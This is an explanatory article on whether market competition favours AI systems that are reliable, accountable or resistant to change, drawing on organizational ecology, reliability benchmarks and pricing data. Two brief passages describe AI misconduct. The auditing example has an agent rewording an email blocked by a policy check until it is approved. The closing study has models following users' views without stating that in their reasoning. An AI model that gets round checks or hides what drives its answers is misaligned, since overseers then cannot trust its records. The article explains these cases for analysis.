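# Market selection among AI products: reliability, retention and resistance to replacement

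## Why might competition favour systems that resist change?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell access to models, which are programs trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code or images, and to agents, which are models given tools and instructions to carry out tasks. Many of these systems are close substitutes. Users and business customers try several and keep only some, and the companies retire older models as newer ones arrive. Market selection is the change in the mix of systems in use that results when customers keep, buy or copy some systems more than others. It can spread traits that nobody set out to promote. A system may spread because it is accurate or cheap, but also because its behaviour rarely varies or because leaving it would take customers time and money.

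The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, two founders of organizational ecology, argued in articles of 1977 and 1984 that competition tends to leave a population full of organizations that are slow to change. According to *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden 1990), the field's main tenet is that organizations come under strong pressure to stay as they are once founded, so populations change mostly through the birth and death of organizations and much less through the reform of existing ones. Hannan and Freeman's argument remains the most fully worked-out account of how competition could reward resistance to change. But they had firms and other formal organizations in mind, and it is an open question whether their reasoning fits a product that its provider can alter overnight.

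### From reliability to inertia

*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) starts from what formal organizations do better than looser groups of people who act together. Kelly and Amburgey, in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (1991), restate this as the ability to perform reliably and the ability to account for what they did.

Reliability means low variation in the quality and timing of what an organization delivers. Clients, investors and members may value it more than efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey give the example of Eastern Airlines' shuttle service, which guaranteed a seat to every passenger who turned up and kept reserve aircraft to do so. On June 12, 1961, Eastern flew an extra aircraft for one passenger because the scheduled flight was full. The extra flight lost money, but the publicity more than made up for the loss.

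Accountability is the ability to document how a result came about and say who is responsible for it. Demand for it is strongest where a product or service carries real risk. A hospital's standing may depend less on whether its patients recover than on whether it can show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedure.

Both abilities require a structure that the organization can reproduce from one day to the next. For the same order to produce the same result next month, next month's roles, rules and routines have to match today's. Organizations achieve this partly by standardizing their routines and partly through what sociologists call institutionalization, in which people come to treat an arrangement as the proper way of doing things. Standard routines and settled expectations also make an organization hard to change, because members defend the arrangements that protect their interests.

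The last step is selection. If buyers and backers withdraw from organizations that are erratic or cannot explain themselves, and those organizations fail more often, the survivors will be reliable and accountable. That makes them highly reproducible and therefore slow to change. Customers ask for punctuality and paperwork, and nobody wants inertia, but the traits are correlated, so selection for reliability and accountability also favours inertia. Hannan and Freeman accordingly treated inertia as a result of selection rather than a starting assumption.

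Whether competition favours systems that resist change depends largely on how closely resistance is tied to reproducibility. If an organization could repeat its work exactly and still change its rules easily, buyers could select for reliability without also selecting for resistance to change.

Inertia in this theory is also relative. Hannan and Freeman called a structure inert when its core features change much more slowly than the conditions around it, so an inert organization may still change. A firm that reorganizes every five years is inert in a trade where conditions shift every few months, but may be quite nimble where they shift once in a generation.

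### The core, and the danger of changing it

Some features of an organization resist change more than others. Hannan and Freeman separated a core from a periphery according to how much a feature bears on the organization's ability to attract resources, and they placed four features in the core:

- the mission, or stated goals, on which the organization rests its claim to support;
- the forms of authority inside it;
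- its basic technology, including the equipment it has paid for and the skills of its staff;
- its marketing strategy in a broad sense, that is, the kinds of customers it serves and the way it draws resources from them.

Arrangements outside an organization's core, such as joint ventures, shared directors and mergers with similar firms, shield the core from uncertainty or widen its contacts. The organization can change them without raising doubts about what it is.

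They predicted from this division that an organization that changes its core should run a greater risk of failing, whereas a change at the periphery should make little difference. Changing the core disrupts reliable performance, at least for a while, and buyers and backers favour reliable performers. Even a reorganization that would lead to a better structure might cause the organization to fail before the new structure is in place.

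Organizations formalize relationships and standardize routines as they age, so inertia should rise steadily and core changes should become rarer. Large organizations rely on formal roles and control systems, which should also make core changes rarer, though Hannan and Freeman considered the effect of size harder to settle than that of age. Change is riskier in complex organizations because it takes longer when many subunits depend on one another, and the risk of failure grows with the length of the attempt.

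Young organizations tend to fail more often than old ones, a pattern researchers call the liability of newness. Arthur Stinchcombe attributed it in 1965 to the effort of learning new roles and the difficulty of winning clients from established rivals. Hannan and Freeman added that reproducibility grows with age, which makes older organizations more likely to survive selection. Singh and Lumsden judged that most of the evidence supported the pattern, but they warned that age may be a proxy for other factors, such as support from outside institutions. They also warned that a population of mixed quality can produce the same pattern even if ageing does not lower any organization's risk of failure, because the weak ones fail first and the stronger ones remain. Hannan still found an age effect in models that allowed for such hidden differences.

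The list of four core features has fared less well. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll called the restriction to that list "unfounded" and noted that researchers had in practice claimed a very wide variety of features as core. They instead define a feature's importance by the consequences of changing it. An organization's architecture is its set of formal rules about units, authority, accounting, pay and so on. When one unit changes its rules, arrangements in the units beneath it that satisfied the old rules may violate the new ones. Those units look for the nearest repair, which puts something else out of line and leads to a cascade of further changes. At General Motors, one of their examples, the decentralization plan of 1920 forced later changes in product policy, coordination and finance that, as Alfred Sloan recalled, nobody could have deduced from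 the plan.

The cascade supplies the mechanism that the 1984 article mostly assumed. A unit that is reorganizing misses more opportunities than one that is not, which leaves the organization with fewer resources and makes it more likely to die. The risk rises with intricacy, the density of connections among units, and with viscosity, the time a unit typically takes to adjust. On this account, a feature is core if changing it sets off a long cascade, which an observer can in principle measure.

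### The inertia theorem

*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) moves from the risk that one organization runs to how a whole population changes. It derives a theorem that the median level of architectural inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations, meaning one that no newcomers enter.

The argument is that organizations differ in how strongly they resist changes to their architecture, and those that resist less will change more often. Each change sets off a cascade of further changes, during which the organization misses opportunities, so organizations that change more often fail at a higher rate. On this account, the typical survivor is more resistant to change than the typical member of the original population, even if no single organization becomes more resistant as it ages.

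According to the article's other theorems, selection pushes harder in this direction as intricacy and structural opacity increase. Structural opacity is the difficulty of seeing how an organization's parts connect. People who cannot foresee how far a change will spread underestimate its cost and start changes they would otherwise avoid. The push weakens as cultural asperity increases, meaning that an organization's norms rule out particular arrangements more strictly.

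The main theorem is hardly surprising as logic, but it is useful because it shows which two assumptions the result needs. The first is that the population is closed. If young, flexible organizations keep arriving, the median can stay the same or fall even though the same deaths occur. The second is that changing an organization's architecture raises its risk of death, which is an empirical claim.

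### A test on airlines

Kelly and Amburgey tested the 1984 theory on the United States airline industry from 1962 to 1985. They chose airlines because inertia should be strong there, since carriers are under pressure to be punctual and accountable, and because the industry's environment changed abruptly on a known date. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry, exit and prices from 1938 until deregulation ended those controls on October 24, 1978.

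The Board had licensed 178 carriers. Kelly and Amburgey lacked adequate size data for 42 of them and compiled a history of each of the other 136. Each history began on June 30, 1962, or at the airline's founding if that was later, and ended when the airline failed or on June 30, 1985, whichever came first. They counted an airline as failed if it shut down or another company absorbed it. Leaving out the absorbed airlines did not change the results.

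Of the four core features they studied one, marketing strategy, and they measured it at two levels. At the business level an airline broadened its strategy when it went from carrying one kind of load, say passengers, to carrying several, and narrowed it when it went back to one. At the corporate level it broadened by diversifying into other companies and narrowed by selling them off. For each of these four changes they estimated a rate

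r(t) = exp(BX),

where X is a list of the airline's characteristics at time t and B holds the weights that best fit the data. A positive weight means that the characteristic goes with more frequent change, a negative weight with less. A similar model of failure included a count of the changes each airline had already made, on the reasoning that the damage from repeated disruption should accumulate.

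The results for age broadly matched Hannan and Freeman's prediction. After controlling for earlier changes, older airlines were less likely to narrow what they carried or to diversify, but age made no significant difference to the other two changes. The support for their prediction about size was weak, since only one of the four changes was less likely at large airlines.

The results did not support the main prediction. None of the four kinds of core change had a significant effect on an airline's risk of failure, and neither did age. The only variable that had an effect was size, with large airlines less likely to fail.

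Kelly and Amburgey expected airlines to change strategy more often after deregulation, but strategic change became less frequent, most clearly at the corporate level. They counted this against inertia theory, though one can doubt that conclusion. Hannan and Freeman define an organization as inert when its core changes slowly compared with its surroundings, and airlines that kept their strategy through the largest upheaval in the industry's history look inert by that standard. The numbers of foundings and failures both jumped after 1978, though the failure rate did not rise, so the industry did change a good deal through the arrival of new carriers. This fits the wider tenet of organizational ecology quite well.

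Airlines that had made any of the four kinds of change were more likely to make the same kind again. This was the strongest pattern in the data, and the 1984 theory had left it out. Kelly and Amburgey called it momentum. They suggested that an organization with practice in changing may develop routines for it, in which case change stops causing the disruption that Hannan and Freeman feared.

The null result on failure is weaker evidence than the abstract's flat wording suggests. The models are based on 62 failures and 89 strategic changes across 136 airlines. Only ten of those changes were cases of corporate narrowing, and their estimated effect on failure was positive (0.72, with a standard error of 0.56), so the data cannot rule out that narrowing raises the risk of failure substantially. The study also did not cover changes that transformed the industry, such as hub-and-spoke routes, complicated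 fares, two-tier labour agreements and frequent-flyer programmes, or examine mission, authority or technology.

Other early tests had mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey report that a study of voluntary organizations in Toronto found that changing the service area or the sponsor raised the risk of failure while changing goals or structure did not, and that a study of California savings and loan associations found three harmful core changes and five harmless ones. Two Toronto studies, one of voluntary organizations and one of day care centres, found that core change became more frequent as organizations grew older, the reverse of the airline result. In 2003 Hannan and colleagues still thought the accumulated research generally supported the theory's basic insights. The early studies alone seem to support a more cautious conclusion, that some core changes are dangerous in some industries and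 that the theory did not predict which ones.

### What selection requires

In this literature, selection has a narrower meaning than the everyday sense of choosing. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) takes its definition from the mathematician George Price. Selection relates an earlier set of things to a later set whose members resemble them, and how common each type becomes depends on how its properties fared in the environment. Human choice may well be among the causes, and in a market it always is in some way, but the overall result need not reflect anyone's decision.

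Selection requires three conditions. The members of a population must vary in some trait. The trait must carry over from the earlier set of members to the later one, either because the same members persist or because copies inherit it. And the trait must affect how many members survive or how many copies they leave. Because traits must carry over, stability is also a precondition for selection, which can only act on traits that last long enough to have consequences. It could not act on a population whose members could all remodel themselves at will.

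Price's equation separates selection from other sources of change. Let z be the trait, let w be the number of survivors or copies that each member leaves, and let a bar mark an average. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄.

The term on the left is the change in the average trait. The covariance term measures selection, which shifts the average because members with more of the trait leave more successors. The remaining term covers change within members, or between a parent and its copy. Average punctuality in a population of airlines rises without selection if every airline becomes more punctual, and by selection alone if the unpunctual ones go bankrupt.

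A small example shows how selection by survival works. Two designs of an AI product begin with 1,000 customers each. Every month the first keeps 95% of its customers and the second keeps 85%. No customers join or switch between the two, and neither design changes. The ratio of the first design's customers to the second's grows by about 12% a month. After twelve months the first design has about 540 customers and the second about 142, so the first has 79% of the remaining customers. After two years it has about 94%.

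If the first design's provider changes it less often, and customers leave the second design because of its changes, the example is a small instance of the inertia theorem. The arithmetic cannot establish that cause, because the figures would be the same if the second design cost more or if an accident had driven its customers away. Hodgson and Knudsen call a bare difference in survival "sorting", and reserve "selection" for cases where somebody has traced the difference to a cause in the environment. In their illustration, a wolverine and an avalanche both kill reindeer, but only the wolverine reliably takes the slow ones.

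The example also illustrates the warning about the liability of newness. The two designs together keep 90% of their customers in the first month and about 92.7% in the twelfth. Retention rises only because most of the weaker design's customers have already left, but someone who saw only the combined figure might conclude that customers grow more loyal with time or that the products had improved.

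Survival of this kind removes variety and adds none, so it slows as the population becomes uniform and stops when only one type is left. Hodgson and Knudsen call it subset selection, because the survivors are always a subset of the original population. In the example, the total also shrinks, from 2,000 customers to about 683 in a year. In what they call generative selection, successful members leave more copies of themselves. Because copying is imperfect and can recombine existing variants, new variation keeps appearing and the process can continue indefinitely.

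A design that keeps its customers better can still lose market share to one that recruits faster. Suppose two designs start with 1,000 customers each. The first loses 5% of its customers a month and gains 3%, so it shrinks by 2% a month. The second loses 15%, but people talk about it and it gains 15%, so it holds steady. After a year the first has about 785 customers and the second still has 1,000, so the design with much the better retention (the share of users who stay) holds only 44% of the market. Hannan and Freeman's argument is about which organisations die, but where market share depends mostly on copying and recruitment, a design can lose customers quickly and still grow if it gains them faster.

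Neither process guarantees improvement. A population can settle on an inferior type because that type had an early lead, or because each user gains from using what others already use. The types that survive are the ones that did well under the conditions they happened to face.

### What survives in the AI market

To claim that selection favours a trait, one must first specify what is surviving. This was easy in the airline study, because an airline is one company with one licence. In the AI market, several things persist or disappear at different times, and each can serve as the unit of selection.

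| Unit | What it is | How it disappears | How others copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces, offered under a name or date | Its provider retires it | Developers train it further or train new models on its output |
| Model line | The succession of versions that a developer releases as one family | The developer stops training successors | Each version passes data, methods and reputation to the next |
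| Agent configuration | A model together with the instructions, tools and settings around it | Its operator switches it off or rewrites it | Other operators reuse the instructions and tools |
| Product | The service a customer uses, such as ChatGPT | Its provider closes it | Rivals imitate its features |
| Provider | The company that offers a model or product | It closes, or another company absorbs it | Imitators and departing staff carry its methods elsewhere |

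A customer's own workflow, the sequence of steps built around a system, may outlast everything in the table.

Whether an event counts as selection depends on the unit being counted. When a provider replaces the model inside a chat service, the product keeps its name and users, but the old model version is gone. This counts as the loss of a unit if the units are model versions, but if they are products, it is a change within a surviving unit and belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation, not the selection term. A market could therefore favour durable products and short-lived models at the same time, and the fact that customers stay with a product is weak evidence about whether they would resist a change of model.

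Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats selection as acting on whole trained models and their lineages. Changes to a single model during training count as development, like an animal's growth, and selection happens when developers copy, modify, deploy, keep or abandon the finished models. Dalla Riva gives three conditions for this selection. Descendant models must inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data. Lineages must differ because of inherited modifications. The chance that developers keep or build on a lineage must rise with its success in deployment, judged on the performance of the whole model.

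If those conditions hold, the population evolves by selection more or less by definition, but the proposition does not show that they hold in the commercial market. Deriving how such a population would evolve takes stronger assumptions, including that the tasks stay roughly constant over the period and that a model's success does not depend on how common its rivals are. In Dalla Riva's experiments, which used very small language models and a built-in rule for reproduction, average risk (a measure of error) drifted downward weakly but persistently over the generations. Others have made larger claims. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, for example, has argued that evolutionary pressure could shape AI systems in ways their developers do not intend.

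Publicly downloadable models provide direct evidence of inheritance by copying. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models for others to adapt. It built family trees by linking each fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further for a particular use, to its parent. Models in the same family shared more traits than models from different families. Traits also changed down the family trees. Licences moved from restrictive and commercial terms towards permissive or "copyleft" ones (which oblige users to share their own versions on the same terms), support for many languages gave way to English alone, and the cards describing the models grew shorter and more alike.

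These shifts are changes between parent and offspring, not selection. A trait can drift this way even if every model leaves the same number of descendants. Laufer and colleagues did find that families vary widely in size, which means that developers copy some models far more than others. Showing selection would also require identifying which traits led developers to prefer the parents of the large families.

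Selection among AI providers raises a different problem, because there are so few large ones. Biologists and philosophers have long disputed whether selection needs a population of competitors that reproduce. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) cites an objection that Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould made to the idea of Gaia, which treats the Earth and its life as one self-regulating system. They objected that Gaia cannot have evolved by natural selection, because there is only one Earth and it has no offspring. The paper also points to insect colonies, clonal organisms and other cases that seem adapted but fit the standard picture badly. There are several leading AI providers, but a single bankruptcy or merger, whatever its cause, would change their average on almost any trait. Claims about selection among providers therefore rest on a handful of histories, compared with well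 over a million for fine-tuned models.

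## Do buyers pay for predictable behaviour?

Hannan and Freeman's argument assumes that buyers prefer suppliers whose work varies little. It applies to AI agents only if some agents are steadier than others of equal average quality and customers favour the steadier ones. Several research groups measured steadiness in 2026. The evidence about customers' preferences is weaker, because prices and usage reflect many things besides reliability.

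### Average success and consistency

Researchers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with checkable results, and report the share it completes. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of tasks on average. The steady agent always completes the same 80% and fails the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any given task each time it tries. Both score about 80% on a single run, so researchers can't distinguish them from a single run. If both attempt every task eight times, the steady agent completes 80% of the tasks on all eight attempts, while the erratic agent does so on only 0.8⁸ of them, or about 17%.

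Customers can learn which jobs a steady agent fails and give those to a person, but they have to check everything an erratic agent does.

Two common measures capture the difference. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task and its attempts are independent, then, averaging over all tasks,

pass^k = average of pᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all k attempts, and pass@k is the share that it completes at least once. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on what an agent achieves with repeated tries and pass^k as a lower bound on its consistent performance. The erratic agent has a pass@8 of almost 100%, against 80% for the steady agent, so it looks better if only the best attempt counts. Counting only the best attempt is sensible for a programmer who can run a coding agent several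 times and keep whichever version passes the tests, but it makes little sense for an agent that issues refunds, because a refund to the wrong customer has already gone out before the second attempt.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) credits the pass^k measure to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have completed about 2% on all eight.

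In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with current models and 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving a bank employee access to an application. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user and works on a company's records, and software then checks that it made every required change and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times. The table gives results for five of the models. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open model, while closed models are available only on their developers' terms.

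| Model | Developer | Weights | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | Moonshot AI | Open | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | Open | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 come close to the two imaginary agents. Their averages differ by about one percentage point, yet Astra succeeded on every attempt at 47% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 at only 18%. A company might not notice the difference at once. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so it was hard to tell from its closing message or list of actions whether it had done the job.

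Errors can also build up within a single long job. If a job has 50 steps and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, that falls to about 8%.

This calculation is too pessimistic for at least some current agents. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks on simulated online services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, which by multiplication predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains. It completed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues think part of the gap comes from their grading, which skips any subtask before the last that no later work depends on. They attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that copes with the early subtasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones too. Clustered failures do less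 damage over a long chain than random ones, for the same reason that the steady agent beats the erratic one over eight attempts. The average across all models still fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on chains of 20, or to 61% when chains that no model ever completed are included.

### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure reliability separately from average success. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, they divide it into four dimensions:

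- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at similar cost;
- robustness, or whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changes in the format of its data;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm follows.

Twelve metrics measure these. The one closest to the two-agent example scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averages the scores. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside the average success rate.

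Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

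Average success rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, whose open-ended web searches can go wrong in more ways. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but consistency improved little. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

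Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but argue that reliability still needs separate study because current models are far from that point. Their argument is somewhat weaker for the strongest models, at least on easy tasks. In tests by Wan and colleagues, where most models averaged above 85%, the strongest models succeeded on all five attempts at a rate only two to four points below their average. For smaller models, the gap was much larger, up to 26 points. Across the 19 models, the rate of success on at least one of five attempts varied by only seven points, while the rate of success on all five varied by 44, so the models differed mostly in consistency.

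In models newer than those in the Princeton study, consistency can vary independently of average success. On the office tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a lower average than GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer, but was more than twice as likely to succeed at a task on all 20 attempts. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36, but Astra earned them on all five runs for 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 for only nine. Reliability lagged well behind capability until mid-2026, and one model's results on two benchmarks are too little to show that the gap has since closed. But they suggest that a developer can now offer a more consistent agent that is no more capable on average, which is the kind of variation that selection for reliability would need.

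How much customers should care about consistency depends on whether anyone checks the work. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can tolerate an inconsistent assistant, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their faults. Nobody catches the mistakes of an agent that works unattended, so an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unfit to run alone. In some uses consistency is a drawback, such as when someone wants new ideas and gets the same list every time.

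### What the market data show

Customers can pay for predictable behaviour only if they can detect it, and a benchmark score from a single run does not show it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time. Customers have to learn how consistent an agent is by using it, or else trust the provider's reputation.

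The most detailed market data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models and pay by the token (a word or piece of a word). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares prices there with an index that combines eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score. In a regression of the logarithm of price on the index and other features of 152 models, openness has a coefficient of about −2, which means that an open model costs about 13% (e⁻²) as much as a comparable closed one.

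Despite this discount, most of the tokens went to closed models. Monthly figures from Demirer and colleagues show that open models' share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, although their introduction says it stayed below 30%. Token shares understate how much customers spent on closed models. If an open token costs a tenth as much as a closed one, open models with 30% of tokens would receive only about 4% of spending.

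Much of the price gap between open and closed models comes from supply. Any company with enough computing power can host an open model, and more than 20 companies offer some of them, so competition pushes their prices down. Most closed models have a single seller. The discount therefore does not measure how much less customers value open models. Customers show how much they value closed models by continuing to buy tokens from them at many times the price.

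In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in OpenRouter's internal records. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, so they have a commercial interest in the market they describe. When they plotted each model's use against its price, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, a price elasticity (the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price) of about −0.05 to −0.07. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is −1.11, around 20 times as large.

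The figures differ because they come from different comparisons. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models without adjusting for quality. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, cost about $1.94 per million tokens and was used thousands of times as much as Qwen 2 7B, which cost about five cents. Good models tend to be both expensive and popular, which hides whatever effect price has on its own. The flat line therefore does not mean that Anthropic could double its prices and keep its customers.

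Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model on the same day, which largely removes differences in model quality. A host that charges 10% less handles about 11% more tokens. When they didn't adjust for which model was hosted, the estimated effect was about half as large (an elasticity of −0.55), which shows how strongly quality can mask the effect of price. The 11% figure partly reflects OpenRouter's software rather than customers' choices, because the software often picks the host automatically, partly on price. Customers can also switch between hosts of one model much more easily than they can give up a model or stop using AI, so the estimate is of little use for judging total demand.

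### Is reliability what the premium buys?

Neither market study measured consistency. Aubakirova and colleagues credit the heavy use of expensive models to "superior reasoning and reliability", but their data consist of prices and token counts, which would look the same if customers were paying for a familiar brand. Demirer and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the index may miss real differences in capability, or that customers discount open models because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or less support.

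The consistency tests offer some support for the reliability explanation. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra completed nearly half of the office tasks on all 20 attempts, and neither open model in the table came close. Most of Astra's advantage over Kimi-K3 would not show up in an index of average scores. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also closed, was only slightly steadier than Kimi-K3. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, open and closed models were mixed together in the rankings at every chain length. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek's open V4 Flash by 3.6 points on the longest chains and cost about 22 times as much per attempt, but the tests used so few simulated settings that this lead could easily be due to chance. These tests also used models from 2026, while the price data end in December 2025, so they cannot show what customers were paying for at the time.

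The prices customers pay for different types of work also fit the reliability explanation poorly. If customers paid for predictability where mistakes have serious consequences, they should pay high prices for legal work. In late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid about $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, the lowest figure Demirer and colleagues mention, and $1.40 for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher). However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and a law firm that cares about reliability may well buy elsewhere.

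Comparing hosts of the same model comes closer to a proper test, because a higher price there cannot reflect a better brand of model or better training. Prices for the same open model varied widely between hosts. Faster output went with higher prices, but neither the delay before the first token nor the length of text a host accepts was clearly related to price. Demirer and colleagues note that hosts sometimes have outages, which customers may care about, but they did not include outages in the analysis. Including them would have measured something close to what Eastern Airlines sold with its guaranteed seat.

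Closed models have more predictable prices than open ones. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. A company that budgets a year ahead might pay extra for stable prices, even though most of the changes in open models' prices were probably cuts.

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people worldwide in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. That category included false statements, inaccuracy and the work of checking answers, so it mixes low average quality with inconsistency. Complaints are also weaker evidence than purchases, because they don't show how much people would give up to avoid the problem.

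On this evidence, reliability plausibly explains part of the premium for closed models, but how much is unknown. Unmeasured capability could explain just as much, and so could trust in the provider's safety, privacy and support. Separating these explanations would require measuring the consistency of models on sale at the same time, then checking whether the more consistent ones sell at higher prices or get more use than others with the same average score.

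### Pinned versions

Customers can also seek predictable behaviour by keeping the model from changing. A company that builds on a provider's model can often choose between a general name, which the provider points to its latest version, and a dated version whose weights stay the same. Choosing the dated version, called pinning, protects the company from unannounced updates that change how the system answers.

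Such an update can do damage even if the new version is better on average. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models' success still depended on the wording of their instructions, especially on open-ended tasks. Instructions that a company has spent months adjusting to one version may therefore work less well with the next, and its staff would have to test everything again.

Pinning does not make a model consistent from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in how models pick words, where the models allowed it, and results still varied between runs of the same version. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. A pinned model's surroundings also change, as companies move databases and revise data formats. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the same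 tests at regular intervals.

Pinning separates two things that Hannan and Freeman expected to find together, a stable product and a provider that is slow to change. The customer gets the same weights every day, while the provider stays free to release new models and change the rest of its business. Demand for stability can therefore keep an old version in use until the provider retires it, without making the provider slower to change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, kept substantial use on OpenRouter after Claude 4 Sonnet appeared, though token counts don't measure how many of its customers stayed for the sake of stability.

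Open models allow a stronger form of pinning, because a customer who downloads the weights can keep them for good. Customers who rent an open model from a host have less certainty, since the host can run the same weights at lower numerical precision or limit how much text the model can take in. In 2025, open models sold at a discount of about 90% to closed models, yet most tokens still went to closed models. This suggests that protection from unannounced changes was not most customers' top priority.

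## Does the market reward accountability?

Hannan and Freeman thought selection favours organizations that are both reliable and accountable. For an AI product, accountability requires a record from which someone can reconstruct a decision, a named party that answers for harm, and behaviour that an auditor can test. Customers may value these things for their own sake, or only when a court, an insurer or a regulator makes them pay for not having them.

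### What an agent has to record

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor who looks into the complaint has to reach a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the agent's action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with the company's policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection that stops anyone from altering the record unnoticed.

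A log that lists only an agent's database query and email may omit that a policy check blocked the first version of the email and that the agent reworded it until a person approved it. An auditor who cannot see the blocked attempt cannot tell a routine email from one that got round the rules. If the policy requires approval but the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot determine whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

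Several companies may share the job of keeping these records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logs of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and that the companies deploying the agent adapt the logs to their own use and protect them from tampering. When several agents work together, it recommends that whoever runs the coordinating software keep their records consistent. Companies don't have to follow this guidance.

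Good records seem fairly easy to produce. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, though that figure leaves out the costs of storage and of protecting private data. Yet only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes. If customers were pressing hard for such protection, it would probably be more common.

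Keeping records does not require an agent to stay the same. A provider can log what a model version did in March and replace that version in April. But an auditor who wants to test a March decision by repeating it needs the March version.

### Why stated reasoning is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out something that shaped the answer, even though it looks like an explanation of the decision.

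Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models questions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt included a clue to the user's own views, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as a batch of emails. They counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without the clue, and calculated

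U = F × (1 − R)

where F is the share of answers that followed the user's preference and R is the share of those in which the reasoning stated a decision to do so. U is then the share of all answers that followed the preference without any record of that decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of them, U is 20%.

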